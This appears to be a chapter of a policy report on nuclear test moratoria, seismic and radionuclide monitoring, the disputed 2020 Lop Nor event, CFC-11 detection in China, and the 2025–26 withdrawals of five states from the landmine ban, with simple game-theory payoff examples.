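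India later gained a commercial reason to keep its moratorium, like the exporters that joined the Montreal Protocol to protect their trade. In 2008, after India's government reaffirmed the moratorium, the countries that export nuclear materials agreed to supply its civilian reactors, even though India had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. American law ends nuclear cooperation with India if India tests again.

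The US Senate voted 51 to 48 against the test ban treaty on 13 October 1999; approval required a two-thirds majority. Opponents argued that the international monitoring network was unfinished and that nobody had shown that the United States could maintain its warheads without exploding any. Since then, only Democratic presidents have supported ratification. The first Trump administration announced in 2018 that it would not seek ratification.

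The US Senate's rejection of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1999 had surprisingly little effect on testing. The United States kept its moratorium, no other power resumed testing, and Russia ratified the treaty eight months later. China has never ratified it, and diplomats widely assume that it is waiting for the United States to ratify first. Governments seem to have cared more about whether the United States tested than about whether it ratified.

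North Korea is the only state to have tested in this century. It left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and carried out its first test in 2006. Its sixth, in September 2017, was by far the largest, probably well over 100 kilotons. The Security Council imposed sanctions after each of the six tests, and China and Russia voted for them. North Korea declared a moratorium in April 2018, before Kim Jong Un met Donald Trump. Kim said at the end of 2019 that he no longer felt bound by it, but North Korea has not tested again.

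None of the other nuclear powers responded to North Korea's tests with a test of their own. In 2016, after North Korea's fifth test and before its sixth, the Security Council adopted its first resolution devoted to the test ban treaty. The Council's five permanent members also said jointly that any nuclear test explosion would defeat the treaty's purpose. As signatories, they are obliged not to do that.

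### Why accusations of secret tests matter

Restraint can hold without a treaty, but suspicion can undo it. Suppose each of three powers gains 3 points from testing, because it can develop better warheads or be surer that its existing ones work, and loses 2 points for each rival that tests.

| Rivals that test | Payoff from restraint | Payoff from testing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 3 |
| One | −2 | 1 |
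| Both | −4 | −1 |

A power gains 3 by testing, whatever its rivals do. If each took the others' conduct as given, all three would test and end up with −1 each, instead of the 0 each would have if none tested.

Now suppose that if one power tests, the other two follow. A power can then no longer gain 3 by testing alone. It has to compare 0, which it gets if the moratorium holds, with the result when all three test:

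3 − (2 × 2) = −1

A power does better to refrain from testing if its rival would test in response. The rival's threat is believable, because a power whose rival has tested gains 3 by testing too. By contrast, the parties to the Montreal Protocol lost some of their own trade by enforcing its trade bans, so a rule obliging them to enforce the bans was more useful there.

Suppose next that one of the powers believes a rival is already testing in secret. It expects a payoff of −2 if it refrains and −1 if it tests openly, in which case the third power also tests. It therefore tests, and the moratorium ends even if the belief was false.

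A government will rarely be certain whether a rival is cheating. If it puts the probability that one rival is cheating at *p*, restraint is worth −2*p* and testing is worth −1, so it tests once *p* is greater than one half. Evidence that makes cheating look slightly more likely may therefore change nothing, or it may raise *p* above one half and lead the government to resume testing. An accusation can also alarm the accused state. Chinese leaders who know that they haven't tested might conclude that the United States is looking for an excuse to test, and start preparing.

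The size of the secret tests matters too. If they are small enough to reduce a rival's payoff by only 0.5 instead of 2, restraint yields −0.5 even when cheating is certain. That is still better than the −1 from testing, so a government that catches a rival cheating can sensibly decide not to respond in kind.

The powers may also gain different amounts from testing. A power that gains only 1 gets −3 if everyone tests. It should refrain even if it is sure that one rival is cheating, since it then loses only 2. A power that gains 5 gets +1 if everyone tests, so the threat that others will follow doesn't deter it.

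The assumption that all powers follow the first to test is too strong, and the example fits close rivals better than nuclear powers in general. The United States, Russia and Britain did not respond to the Chinese and French tests of the 1990s with tests of their own. China had tested far less than the United States or Russia, so a few more explosions did little to change the balance between them. The end of the series was also in sight, and an American test would probably have wrecked the negotiations. North Korea's tests did not make the Russian or American arsenal any less effective against the other. But Pakistan felt directly threatened by India and tested within three weeks of India's tests.

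It also assumes that rivals follow at once. If they needed a year to prepare, the first power to test would gain 3 in that year and lose 1 each year after, so its total would turn negative only in the fifth year, which an impatient government might accept. In practice the United States would have trouble getting such a lead. The Arms Control Association estimates that the country would need at least 18 months to prepare a simple demonstration explosion, and that one yielding useful data would take three years or more and several hundred million dollars. Russia and China would see the preparations and could start their own.

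### Threats and accusations since 2019

In May 2019 the head of American military intelligence, General Robert Ashley, said that Russia was probably not keeping its test moratorium to the treaty's standard, which allows no explosive yield. When a reporter asked whether Russia was carrying out such tests, he said only that it had the capability. Russia's foreign minister called the accusation "a crude provocation".

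A year later, officials in the first Trump administration discussed a quick American test. One of them thought it would pressure Russia and China in arms talks. In the example, this would be a threat to accept −1 instead of 0, in the hope that the others would make concessions to avoid it. The administration did not pursue the idea.

Russia withdrew its ratification of the treaty in 2023. According to Mukhatzhanova and Alvira's *Key Issues for the 2026 NPT Review Conference*, Russian officials presented this as a response to the American failure to ratify, and said that Russia would test only if the United States tested first. Russia kept its signature and its laws implementing the treaty. The withdrawal gave Russia the same legal position as the United States, and no one has shown that it changed Russian activity at the test site.

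On 30 October 2025, hours before he was due to meet Xi Jinping, Trump wrote on social media that he had told the Department of War "to start testing our Nuclear Weapons on an equal basis". His meaning was unclear. Lewis and Stein (2025), in *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, point out that the department does not test nuclear weapons. The Department of Energy does, constantly and in many ways that involve no nuclear explosion. Some listeners thought Trump meant missiles. In a television interview recorded the next day, he said that Russia and China were testing in secret and that the United States would test too. Two days later his energy secretary, Chris Wright, said the planned tests were "non-critical", meaning that they involve no nuclear explosion.

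Trump was describing a form of conditional restraint when he said the United States should test nuclear weapons if other countries were testing them. Whether this makes sense depends on whether those countries really were testing and how much they gained from the tests.

Russia's reply was conditional too. Its deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said Russia would resume testing only if the United States did first, as AP's *Head of organization overseeing nuclear test ban treaty issues warning* (2026) reports. Vladimir Putin also told his officials to draw up proposals for possibly preparing for tests. In November 2026 another Russian diplomat, Mikhail Ulyanov, promised "appropriate and proportionate" countermeasures to any foreign test and said it would be too optimistic to rule out a return to testing, according to Comănescu.

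A day after Trump's announcement, the United States cast the only vote against the General Assembly committee's annual resolution in support of the test ban. 174 states voted in favor and four abstained. American diplomats said their government was not seeking ratification and so could not support calls for it. Like Russia's vote against the landmine resolution in 2024, the American vote suggests that a major military power no longer saw a reason to hide its position.

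The American accusations became more specific in February 2026. Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament that Russia and China had broken their moratoria. He said that China had carried out a nuclear explosion at Lop Nor, its test site in the western desert, on 22 June 2020 and had tried to hide it. The available seismic records are not enough to confirm or rule out a nuclear explosion. China denied the charge and accused the United States of "political manipulation" and of evading its own duty to disarm.

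The United States has so far responded to the hidden tests it alleges by working to improve detection. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) describes an American experiment with ordinary explosives, meant to make such tests easier to spot. The example of the test halt suggests that a government should respond this way if it is unsure whether its rival is cheating and would lose if everyone resumed testing.

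Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty met in the spring of 2026 for their regular review, which had not produced an agreed document since 2010. Mukhatzhanova and Alvira had warned beforehand that testing would divide them. The United States was likely to want criticism of China, and the European Union wanted criticism of Russia's withdrawal. The non-aligned countries would not support either, and proposed wording aimed at the United States that the Europeans would hesitate to back. *Чего с них ДЗЯть-то*, in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, calls the conference a failure. Testing was only one of the disputes, and the meeting took place during the war over Iran's nuclear programme. But a promise to end testing had helped to make the treaty permanent in 1995, and by 2026 its members could not jointly reaffirm it.

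The United States, China and Russia have kept talking. American and Chinese officials met quietly during 2026 to discuss the testing allegations, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). On 19 November, Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their joint statement contained no steps to limit weapons, but Xi left out China's usual demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts to their arsenals before it would negotiate.

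As of early December 2026, no state had announced a nuclear test and no independent body had confirmed one since North Korea's in September 2017. Very small explosions may escape detection, so no one can know that all signatories are complying with the treaty, although IPPNW writes that they are. Kommersant's *Глава ПК ОДВЗЯИ предупредил об «эффекте домино» в случае новых ядерных испытаний* likewise rejects Trump's claim about secret tests as a factual error, which is also the Russian government's position. There is much better evidence that the powers have not carried out large tests, the only kind that would do much to improve their weapons.

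Several proposals aim to make restraint easier to trust. Robert Floyd, the head of the test ban organisation, told reporters in April that China, Russia and the United States should find a way to ratify together, so that none would be bound before the others. Deep Cuts' *Preserving the Moratorium on Explosive Nuclear Weapons testing* recommends that the three open their test sites to one another and discuss what each thinks its moratorium forbids. In the example, opening the test sites would lower *p*. The discussions would address a different danger, that two governments might carry out the same experiment and disagree about whether it was a test.

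### Whether the powers had finished testing anyway

The powers might have stopped testing mainly because they no longer needed tests, rather than because of the treaty or mutual deterrence. The timing gives this view some support. Deep Cuts credits the treaty with establishing the worldwide halt, but all five recognised powers had stopped testing before it opened for signature. They also stopped after very different numbers of tests, according to the Arms Control Association's tally.

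| State | Nuclear tests | Last test |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,030 | 1992 |
| Soviet Union | 715 | 1990 |
| France | 210 | 1996 |
| Britain | 45 | 1991 |
| China | 45 | 1996 |
| North Korea | 6 | 2017 |
| India | 3 | 1998 |
| Pakistan | 2 | 1998 |

The tally counts explosions set off together as one test, so India's five explosions of May 1998 count as two of the country's three tests.

The argument that states stopped testing because they no longer needed to is strongest for the United States. Most of its tests had served to develop new designs. By 1992 it had a full range of working warheads and, with the Cold War over, no urgent reason to design more. The Clinton administration built up a program called *stockpile stewardship* to maintain the warheads without testing. Engineers take warheads apart each year to look for ageing components and replace those that have deteriorated.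 Physicists simulate explosions on supercomputers and check the results against records of old tests and data from subcritical and giant-laser experiments. The heads of the weapons laboratories report every year on whether the warheads remain reliable or a test has become necessary.

The programme was unproven when the Senate voted in 1999 but has since worked better than its designers expected. Brandon Williams, who runs the agency responsible for American warheads, told senators at his confirmation hearing in 2025 that the United States had collected more test data than any other country and that he would not advise testing.

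However, stewardship is partly a result of the halt. The United States developed it because Congress had stopped the tests and Clinton wanted a permanent ban. The weapons laboratories supported a ban only on the understanding that stewardship would be funded. The United States may therefore have needed tests in 1992 even though it does not need them in 2026. Bush's objections, and the joint test already set up in its tower, suggest that the American government still wanted to test when it stopped.

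Townhall's *Here's Why Palmer Luckey Thinks the US Needs to Start Testing Nuclear* (2026) reports that Luckey, the founder of the defence company Anduril, still sees a need for nuclear tests. He argued in November 2026 that nobody knows how modern electronics would survive a nuclear blast, because the models date from a time when transistors were thousands of times larger. This argument differs from the one about old warheads, and stewardship answers only part of it. But the tests he recalls, with rows of trucks and household appliances facing the blast, took place above ground, and the United States gave those up in a separate treaty in 1963, which is in force and binds it. Underground tests can expose equipment to radiation but cannot fully reproduce the effects of an explosion high above a continent, which worry him most.

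The American testing record also means that a ban favours the United States. The US National Academy of Sciences concluded in 2012 that even experienced nuclear powers probably could not deploy new kinds of strategic weapons, beyond the designs they had already tested, without several explosions of more than a kiloton each. The United States has tested a much wider range of designs than China, so if everyone resumed testing, China would learn more from each additional test than the United States would. Losey (2025), in *Experts*, found specialists agreed that other countries would follow an American test and use the chance to catch up.

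In the example's terms, the United States may gain 1 from testing and China 5. If so, the American government should hold back even if it is sure that China has tested in secret, particularly if the tests were small. According to the Arms Control Association, hydronuclear tests would at most let an experienced nuclear power confirm that a crude weapon works, with the force of some tens of tonnes of explosive, and no such power plausibly needs one. Trump's accusation, even if true, is therefore a weak reason for the United States to test.

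China's restraint is harder to explain by a lack of need, because it was still developing smaller warheads for new missiles when it stopped testing in July 1996, after 45 tests, and it had no simulation programme comparable to the American one. It stopped that month because the treaty was approaching. Since it still wanted to test, its halt is good evidence of the treaty's influence. The main doubt is that China may have hurried through its final tests until it had the designs it needed. France clearly did something similar, so the French halt is weaker evidence.

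China's conduct since then also suggests that fear of imitation isn't the whole explanation. China has been expanding its arsenal quickly and might well gain more than the other powers if all of them tested. Yet it has not tested openly in thirty years, and it rejects as slander the charge that it has tested in secret. Presumably it expects testing to harm it in other ways. An open test would damage its claim to be a responsible power and offend the many countries without nuclear weapons whose support it seeks, and it might encourage Japan or South Korea to build nuclear weapons. The treaty does not create all of these harms, but it makes them larger by giving nearly every government a single rule with no exceptions.

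India may have even more to gain from testing again. It says that a device it tested in 1998 was a hydrogen bomb that worked as designed. K. Santhanam, a senior scientist who had helped to prepare the tests, said publicly in 2009 that it had exploded with much less force than intended. Some foreign seismologists had already concluded the same. India has conducted three tests, too few to settle the question by simulation as the United States could. Two or three large explosions might give it a reliable hydrogen bomb, but the first would endanger the supply of foreign uranium for its reactors and almost certainly lead Pakistan to test.

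India would lose much less by testing if the United States tested first. Washington could hardly punish India for doing the same, and other suppliers of uranium would find it harder to object. American restraint therefore discourages India from testing, although neither country has ratified the treaty and India has not signed it.

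## Detecting what states do without their consent

None of the three treaties, which cover nuclear testing, CFCs and landmines, lets inspectors enter a state that has not accepted it, so the parties have to rely on witnesses and on instruments outside that state's control. Seismometers on other continents can detect a large underground nuclear explosion, so India can find out without permission whether the United States has tested a weapon. CFCs drift out of the country that releases them, so they can be measured elsewhere. Mines stay in the ground, but the people they injure and the videos soldiers film of themselves laying them provide evidence of their use.

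### The test ban network

The test ban treaty provides for an International Monitoring System of 16 laboratories and 321 stations, which use four technologies. By February 2026 the test ban organisation had certified 307 of these 337 facilities, or 91 per cent, according to Floyd (2026).

| Technology | Planned stations | What the stations record |
|---|---|---|
| Seismic | 50 primary, 120 auxiliary | Waves in the ground |
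| Hydroacoustic | 11 | Sound in the oceans |
| Infrasound | 60 | Sound in the air too low for people to hear |
| Radionuclide | 80 | Radioactive dust and, at 40 stations, radioactive xenon gas |

A state must agree to host a monitoring station, but stations can detect nuclear tests in other countries without their consent. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty's monitoring network detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests, although North Korea hosts no stations.

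Analysts detect underground tests mainly with seismic stations. They compare the times at which a wave reaches several stations to calculate where and when it started. The network is designed to have at least three primary stations within 20 degrees, or about 2,200 kilometres, of any point on the continents (Kitov, 2026, *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*). To distinguish an explosion from an earthquake, analysts look at the depth of the source and the mix of waves. An explosion produces strong compressional waves because it pushes outwards in every direction, while an earthquake produces stronger shear waves because two blocks of rock slide past each other.

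Seismic waves alone cannot prove that an explosion was nuclear, because enough ordinary explosive shakes the ground in the same way. Science News reports that after North Korea's first test, in October 2006, seismologists placed the blast no more than a few kilometres deep, but some of the usual signs of an explosion were less distinct than they expected. Two weeks later, a station at Yellowknife in northern Canada picked up radioactive xenon, which showed that the blast was nuclear. The monitoring network found no xenon after the 2009 test, and after the 2013 test it took 55 days to turn up at a station in Japan. The late or missing evidence mattered little because North Korea had announced these tests, but it would matter much more if a government denied having tested.

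North Korea's sixth nuclear test, in 2017, registered a magnitude of 6.3 on American instruments. *North Korea's Underground Nuclear Tests Are Reactivating Dormant Earthquake Fault Lines* (Phelan, 2026) reports that scientists have recorded 1,399 earthquakes in the area since the tests began. Analysts watching for small tests there must now rule out many more natural tremors.

### Small tests and muffled tests

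Floyd (2025), in *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO*, claimed that the CTBTO's monitoring network "can and will detect any nuclear weapon test explosion anywhere on the planet". Three months later he gave a detection threshold of about 500 tonnes of TNT, roughly 3 per cent of the force of the Hiroshima bomb. His earlier claim is more plausible for tests by new nuclear states. In April 2026, AP reported, he told reporters that any state developing a nuclear weapon would need to test one, and that everyone would know. The network detected North Korea's first test, which had a force of less than 1,000 tonnes of TNT.

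Seismologists estimate an explosion's force from its magnitude. A common formula for hard rock, where *Y* is the force in thousands of tonnes of TNT, is:

magnitude = 4.45 + 0.75 × log₁₀ *Y*

By this formula, an explosion of 500 tonnes has a magnitude of about 4.2, and one of 10 tonnes about 2.95. For each one-unit drop in magnitude, the waves are ten times smaller and there are roughly ten times as many natural earthquakes to sort through.

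The detection threshold varies from place to place. Analysts can find much weaker signals by comparing new recordings with those of earlier events at the same spot, which Kitov says can lower the threshold tenfold. According to a 2020 report cited in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026), this method might reveal explosions of a few tonnes at known test sites. It works less well at a new site, where there is no earlier explosion to compare with.

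A state can also muffle a test by setting it off in a large underground cavity, which seismologists call *decoupling*. A bomb packed tightly in rock crushes the rock around it and drives a strong wave outwards. In a cavity the hot gas expands first, so it presses less violently on the walls and passes less energy to the rock. According to Liang, the US National Academies found in 2012 that the best result on record, in salt, made a test look 70 times smaller, and that hard rock would make one look 20 to 40 times smaller.

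Taken at face value, a factor of 20 would let a state hide a 10,000-tonne test below a threshold of 500 tonnes, but a larger bomb needs a larger cavity. Kitov gives a radius of about 20 metres for 1,000 tonnes, so 10,000 tonnes would need ten times the volume, or some 335,000 cubic metres. The state would have to dig out the rock without being detected by satellite, stop radioactive gas from escaping through cracks, and rely on muffling whose strength it could not know in advance. The Arms Control Association notes that the National Academies thought a complete network and well-funded national intelligence would probably detect tests of several thousand tonnes despite such measures.

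Distant sensors can do little to detect hydronuclear tests, which the United States accuses Russia of conducting. The ordinary explosive that starts such a test may release more energy than the chain reaction does, so from outside the test looks like a permitted subcritical experiment. Deep Cuts recommends placing neutron detectors at the test sites, which could show whether a chain reaction had sustained itself. *Neutrino monitoring of explosions for excluding fission yield* (2026) considers a neutrino detector within about 100 kilometres, which could set an upper limit on how much of an explosion's energy came from fission. The neutron detectors would need the consent of the state that runs the site, and a neutrino detector near Lop Nor would need China's consent because Lop Nor lies far inside the country.

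The American experiments that use ordinary explosives to improve detection have also given other states reason to want such instruments. The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026) reports one on 30 September 2026, and Russia has questioned earlier ones in Nevada.

Experts may disagree even when they have good regional data. *Reexamination confirming additional seismic evidence* attributes a tiny tremor near North Korea's test site on 12 May 2010 to a small nuclear test, partly because other researchers had found radioactive traces. Won-Young Kim, Paul Richards and their colleagues studied the same tremor and concluded that it was an earthquake.

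### The disputed event of 22 June 2020

The American accusation that China tested in secret at Lop Nor also rests on a very small event. On 6 February 2026 the test ban organisation said that it had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test at the time of the alleged test. NPR (2026) reported that Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control researcher, found no sign of one in public data either. On 17 February Christopher Yeaw of the US State Department said that a station at Makanchi in Kazakhstan, about 720 kilometres from Lop Nor, had recorded an event of magnitude 2.75 at 9:18 Greenwich Mean Time. The same day Floyd confirmed that the network had recorded "two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart". He said they were far too small for the organisation to identify their cause from these data alone.

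Ten Chinese tests between 1990 and 1996 had magnitudes of 4.9 to 6.5, according to the Redwood Coast Tsunami Work Group (2026), so even the weakest produced waves more than a hundred times larger than those of the 2020 event. Yeaw nevertheless said there was very little chance that the 2020 event was anything but an explosion. NORSAR, a Norwegian foundation that monitors for nuclear tests, agreed that the mix of waves could fit an explosion. But its head of seismology, Ben Dando, says in NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026) that the signal was weak and came from a single station. An earthquake can look much the same under those conditions, and NORSAR could neither confirm nor refute the accusation.

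Seismologists could say much more about a larger, magnitude-4.8 event near Lop Nor in February 2022. *The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor earthquake* (Gibbons, Chaves and Fisk, 2022) compared recordings from across central Asia and found that the event looked more like earlier earthquakes in the region than like China's tests.

The location of the 2020 event is also uncertain. American officials place it at the test site, but Deep Cuts points out that Floyd's coordinates are more than 100 kilometres from the site's northern edge. His two points are also about 60 kilometres apart.

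*China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026), from the Berlin research institute SWP, argues that the American accusation should be taken seriously, though it concedes that the evidence is inconclusive. It interprets the second signal as a cavity collapsing after a muffled explosion. The State Department estimates from the seismic data that the explosion was equivalent to 10 tonnes of TNT. If a cavity made it look 20 to 40 times smaller, the real figure was 200 to 400 tonnes. Liang reports that tests of this size can help improve weapon designs, so China would have had a reason to hide one.

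But both signals would have to come from the same place, and the published coordinates do not support that. The signals were so weak that the coordinates may be wrong by tens of kilometres, but then they cannot show that the event happened beneath the test site either. The estimate of 200 to 400 tonnes also assumes there was a cavity. Without one, the signal would fit about 10 tonnes of ordinary explosive.

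Kitov searched three days of data for signals that routine processing had missed and found 30 possible events in the wider region, 12 of them on 22 June. Because the events clustered in certain hours of the day, he suspects that most came from mining and other industry. The disputed signal falls within those hours. Analysts have not reviewed these automatic detections, and Kitov does not examine the disputed signal. Yeaw says the disputed signal does not match mining. Still, if small blasts are common in the region, a weak signal that resembles an explosion is poor evidence of a nuclear test.

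CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* found no sign of a test either, though China would have tried to hide one from satellites. A secret test remains possible, and the United States may have unreleased intelligence. The public evidence is too weak to show that a test was more likely than not.

An on-site inspection might have answered the question. The treaty would let inspectors search up to 1,000 square kilometres for radioactive gas, aftershocks and disturbed ground if 30 of the 51 members of its Executive Council agreed. But until the treaty enters into force, the council will not exist, and no state can demand an inspection or use the treaty's procedure for seeking an explanation. One gas they would look for, argon-37, forms when neutrons from an explosion strike calcium in the rock. Half of it decays every 35 days, so almost none would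 have remained by the time the United States made its accusation.

### CFC-11 from eastern China

Scientists have more time to detect illegal CFC production than a nuclear test, because a factory may run for years while a test is over in an instant. In May 2018 Stephen Montzka, a chemist at the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, and his colleagues reported that annual global emissions of CFC-11 had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or a quarter, since 2012. Manufacturers had mainly used the gas to make insulating foam, and governments had reported almost no production since 2006.

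Montzka's team measured air at remote places around the world, where the gas is well mixed. CFC-11 lasts about fifty years in the atmosphere, so its total amount falls only slowly. Scientists estimate emissions with a simple sum:

emissions = amount destroyed + change in the total amount

In round numbers, suppose the air holds 5 million tonnes of a gas and sunlight destroys 2 per cent of it, or 100,000 tonnes, in a year. If the total falls by only 45,000 tonnes, emissions must have replaced the other 55,000, and if it falls by 32,000, they must have been 68,000.

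Changes in air circulation could also slow the fall in CFC-11 concentrations. But the gap in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres widened too, which suggested a new source in the north, and air samples from Hawaii pointed to eastern Asia. Old foam still leaks CFC-11, but the leaks would have had to speed up abruptly to explain the rise in emissions.

A year later Matthew Rigby, Sunyoung Park and their colleagues traced much of the increase to eastern China, using stations on the South Korean island of Jeju and the Japanese island of Hateruma. CFC-11 levels there rose sharply when the wind brought air from eastern China, and these peaks had grown since 2012. The team used weather models to reconstruct the air's path and worked out which pattern of emissions would best explain the measurements. Emissions from eastern China had risen from about 6,400 tonnes a year in 2008–2012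 to 13,400 in 2014–2017, mainly in Shandong and Hebei provinces. This rise accounted for roughly 40 to 60 per cent of the global increase. The source of the rest was unclear, because much of the world is too far from any suitable station.

The models could identify provinces but not individual factories. In 2018 the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, contacted Chinese foam companies, and 18 of them across ten provinces confirmed that they used CFC-11. Chinese authorities began inspecting foam makers and closing illegal plants. By 2019 emissions from eastern China had fallen to about 5,000 tonnes. Global emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, to 52,000 tonnes, close to their level before the rise. The timing strongly suggests that the published findings prompted the inspections.

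China was already a party, so the case shows how well scientists can measure emissions from a distance but is not an example of influence on a non-party. The stations on Jeju and Hateruma would have detected a non-party's emissions equally well, but that state's government could have replied that it had never agreed to stop.

### How the Landmine Monitor works

No instrument in one country can detect a mine in another, and the landmine treaty has no inspectors, so in June 1998 the campaign against landmines set up its own monitoring project, now called the Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor. More than a dozen researchers cover over thirty countries, collecting public information and asking governments for corrections. They sometimes visit affected areas, but the Monitor does not send them into danger or report from war zones. Several governments help pay for the work. The United States,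 which has not joined the treaty, pays for research on casualties and clearance but not on governments' policies towards the ban.

Casualty records from hospitals, clearance teams and the press show where mines are. If people start stepping on mines in fields that farmers had used safely for years, someone has probably laid new ones. Factory markings can show a mine's type, maker and year of production. Markings on mines in Ukraine showed that Russia had made some of its POM-3s as recently as 2021. Combatants also post videos of themselves laying mines, and researchers can often identify the model from its shape and the place from landmarks.

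A marking shows who made a mine but not who laid it. Russia and Ukraine both inherited PFM-1 mines from the Soviet Union, so either could have fired the ones scattered around the Ukrainian city of Izium, which Human Rights Watch investigated in 2022. It concluded that Ukraine had fired them, partly because they had landed near Russian positions while Russian forces held the city.

Researchers cannot look inside military warehouses, which is why estimates of China's stockpile could stay very wrong for so long. A lack of reports from a closed country such as North Korea is poor evidence that its army has stopped laying mines. The evidence can also take a long time to appear in print. The edition published in December 2025, for example, mainly covered 2024.

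### How detection supports restraint and stigma

The three kinds of monitoring differ in how quickly they produce evidence and in how precisely they identify who is responsible.

| Activity | Usual delay | How surely outsiders can attribute it |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear test above 500 tonnes | Hours for the location, weeks for radioactive proof | Usually with confidence, because the location identifies the state |
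| Very small or muffled test | May never come to light | Poorly without access to the site |
| CFC emissions | Several years | To a region or province, if stations are close enough |
| Use of antipersonnel mines | Days for a video, up to years for other evidence | Well from footage, less well from the mine alone |

Mutual restraint needs detection because governments can respond only to tests they know about. In the earlier example of three nuclear powers, a power gains 3 by testing alone but ends up with −1 if the others follow. If they detect a secret test with probability *d*, the test is worth:

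3 × (1 − *d*) − *d* = 3 − 4*d*

The expected payoff from a secret test falls below 0, the payoff from restraint, once the probability of detection, *d*, exceeds three quarters. If a small secret test gains only 0.5, a probability above one third is enough to deter it. But rivals may ignore a small test, so monitoring probably deters small tests less than calculated here.

The absence of a signal is useful too. Suppose a government thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a rival has tested. If the network would have detected 95 per cent of tests of that size, detecting nothing reduces the chance to about 1 per cent. If it would have detected only 10 per cent, the chance falls only to 18 per cent. Monitoring can therefore end most fears about large tests, but it barely reduces suspicions about small ones, which are the subject of the current accusations.

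Stigma depends on evidence that other governments and the public believe. A video of soldiers laying mines can persuade people who couldn't interpret seismic data, although Russia and Myanmar have kept using mines despite ample evidence against them. Accusations based on secret intelligence are harder to use to stigmatize a state. Mukhatzhanova and Alvira report that Yeaw acknowledged some countries might not fully trust American assessments. The monitoring network, by contrast, shares its data with all the treaty's signatories, including China and the United States, so their experts can check one another's claims.

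Shared data can also help a state that is falsely accused. After two earthquakes in northern Iran in late 2024, people on social media claimed that Iran had secretly tested a nuclear weapon. Floyd rejected the claim, Rudaw reports, and could point to his organisation's own analysis, which mattered because few governments would have taken Iran's word alone.

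## Why five states left the landmine ban in 2025 and 2026

Russia has not joined the Mine Ban Treaty, but its invasion of Ukraine led five members to leave. Between December 2025 and February 2026, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, became the first states to withdraw from the treaty.

### The withdrawals

On 18 March 2025, the defence ministers of Poland and the three Baltic states jointly recommended leaving the landmine ban. Two weeks later, Finland's prime minister announced that his government was preparing to leave too. Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor lists when each state gave notice and when its withdrawal was due to take effect.

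| State | Joined | Gave notice | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia | 2004 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Latvia | 2005 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Lithuania | 2003 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | 2012 | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | 2012 | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

Withdrawal met almost no opposition in parliament. Lithuania's parliament voted to leave by 107 to none, with three abstentions (Babel, *Lithuania to withdraw from the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention*). Poland's lower house voted to leave by 413 to 15 (Bereziuk, *Poland to withdraw from the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention*).

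Article 20 of the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention, as quoted on the convention's website, gives every party the right to leave. A departing state must notify the other parties, the United Nations and the Security Council, and fully explain its reasons. It must then obey the treaty for another six months. If it is in an armed conflict when the six months end, it must keep obeying the treaty until the conflict is over.

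This last condition stops a government from dropping the ban when it is most tempted to use mines. But it also gives a government that fears war a reason to leave early. If Russia had attacked Lithuania in the autumn of 2025, Lithuania would have had to fight the whole war without antipersonnel mines or break the treaty. Finland's prime minister said in April 2025 that his country was "not currently facing an immediate military threat", and that leaving would allow it to prepare.

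### The reasons they gave

Poland complained directly about the states that had not joined the treaty. In its withdrawal notice, published in the United Nations' *Poland* (2025), it said that hostile states could exploit the "military asymmetry created by our legal and moral restraint". Two months earlier, Poland had told the other parties that "effective disarmament cannot be one-sided".

Lithuania gave more military detail in its own notice, published in the United Nations' *Lithuania* (2025). It said the mines would help its army "effectively restrict enemy invasion and movement", strengthen other barriers, and wear down attacking soldiers. It added that belonging to the treaty did not protect a country from other states' mines, since Russia had mined Ukraine even though Ukraine was a party.

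Finland cited its "defence needs in the deteriorated security environment" in *Finland presented the instrument of withdrawal from the Ottawa Anti-Personnel Landmines Convention* (Finland's Foreign Ministry, 2025). In *Statement by the Estonian, Latvian, Lithuanian, and Polish Ministers of Defence* (Poland's Ministry of National Defence, 2025), the four ministers said they wanted to give their forces "flexibility and freedom of choice" in defending NATO's eastern border.

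Estonia also signed that statement and left the ban, although its defence minister, Hanno Pevkur, said on the day of the statement that the country had "no plans to develop, stockpile, or use" the mines. He explained that the region should decide "in solidarity and coordination", Euronews (2025) reported.

Estonia's forces had not asked to leave either. In December 2024 their commander, Andrus Merilo, told a parliamentary committee that an assessment had found "currently no need for us to withdraw", according to the Monitor. Latvia's commander had said much the same in January 2024. In October 2024 Finland and the other Nordic countries had reaffirmed their commitment to the treaty and urged all states to join it.

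Doubt about American help may explain more of the change than the threat from Russia, whose army did not become much more dangerous between December 2024 and March 2025. Donald Trump had returned to office in January and briefly suspended military aid to Ukraine in early March. The four ministers did not mention any such doubt, but they would have gained little by questioning an ally's reliability in public.

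They also wanted to send a signal. Lithuania's Ministry of National Defence called the joint recommendation "a strategic message" that the four countries would use every possible means of defence. According to the Russian news site The Insider, Tamar Gabelnick, the director of the campaign against landmines, thinks the governments were trying to show their own people that they were doing something. She argues that mines cannot stop drones, which now dominate the fighting in Ukraine. Gabelnick is an interested party, and mines can still slow infantry, but her explanation fits Estonia better than military need does.

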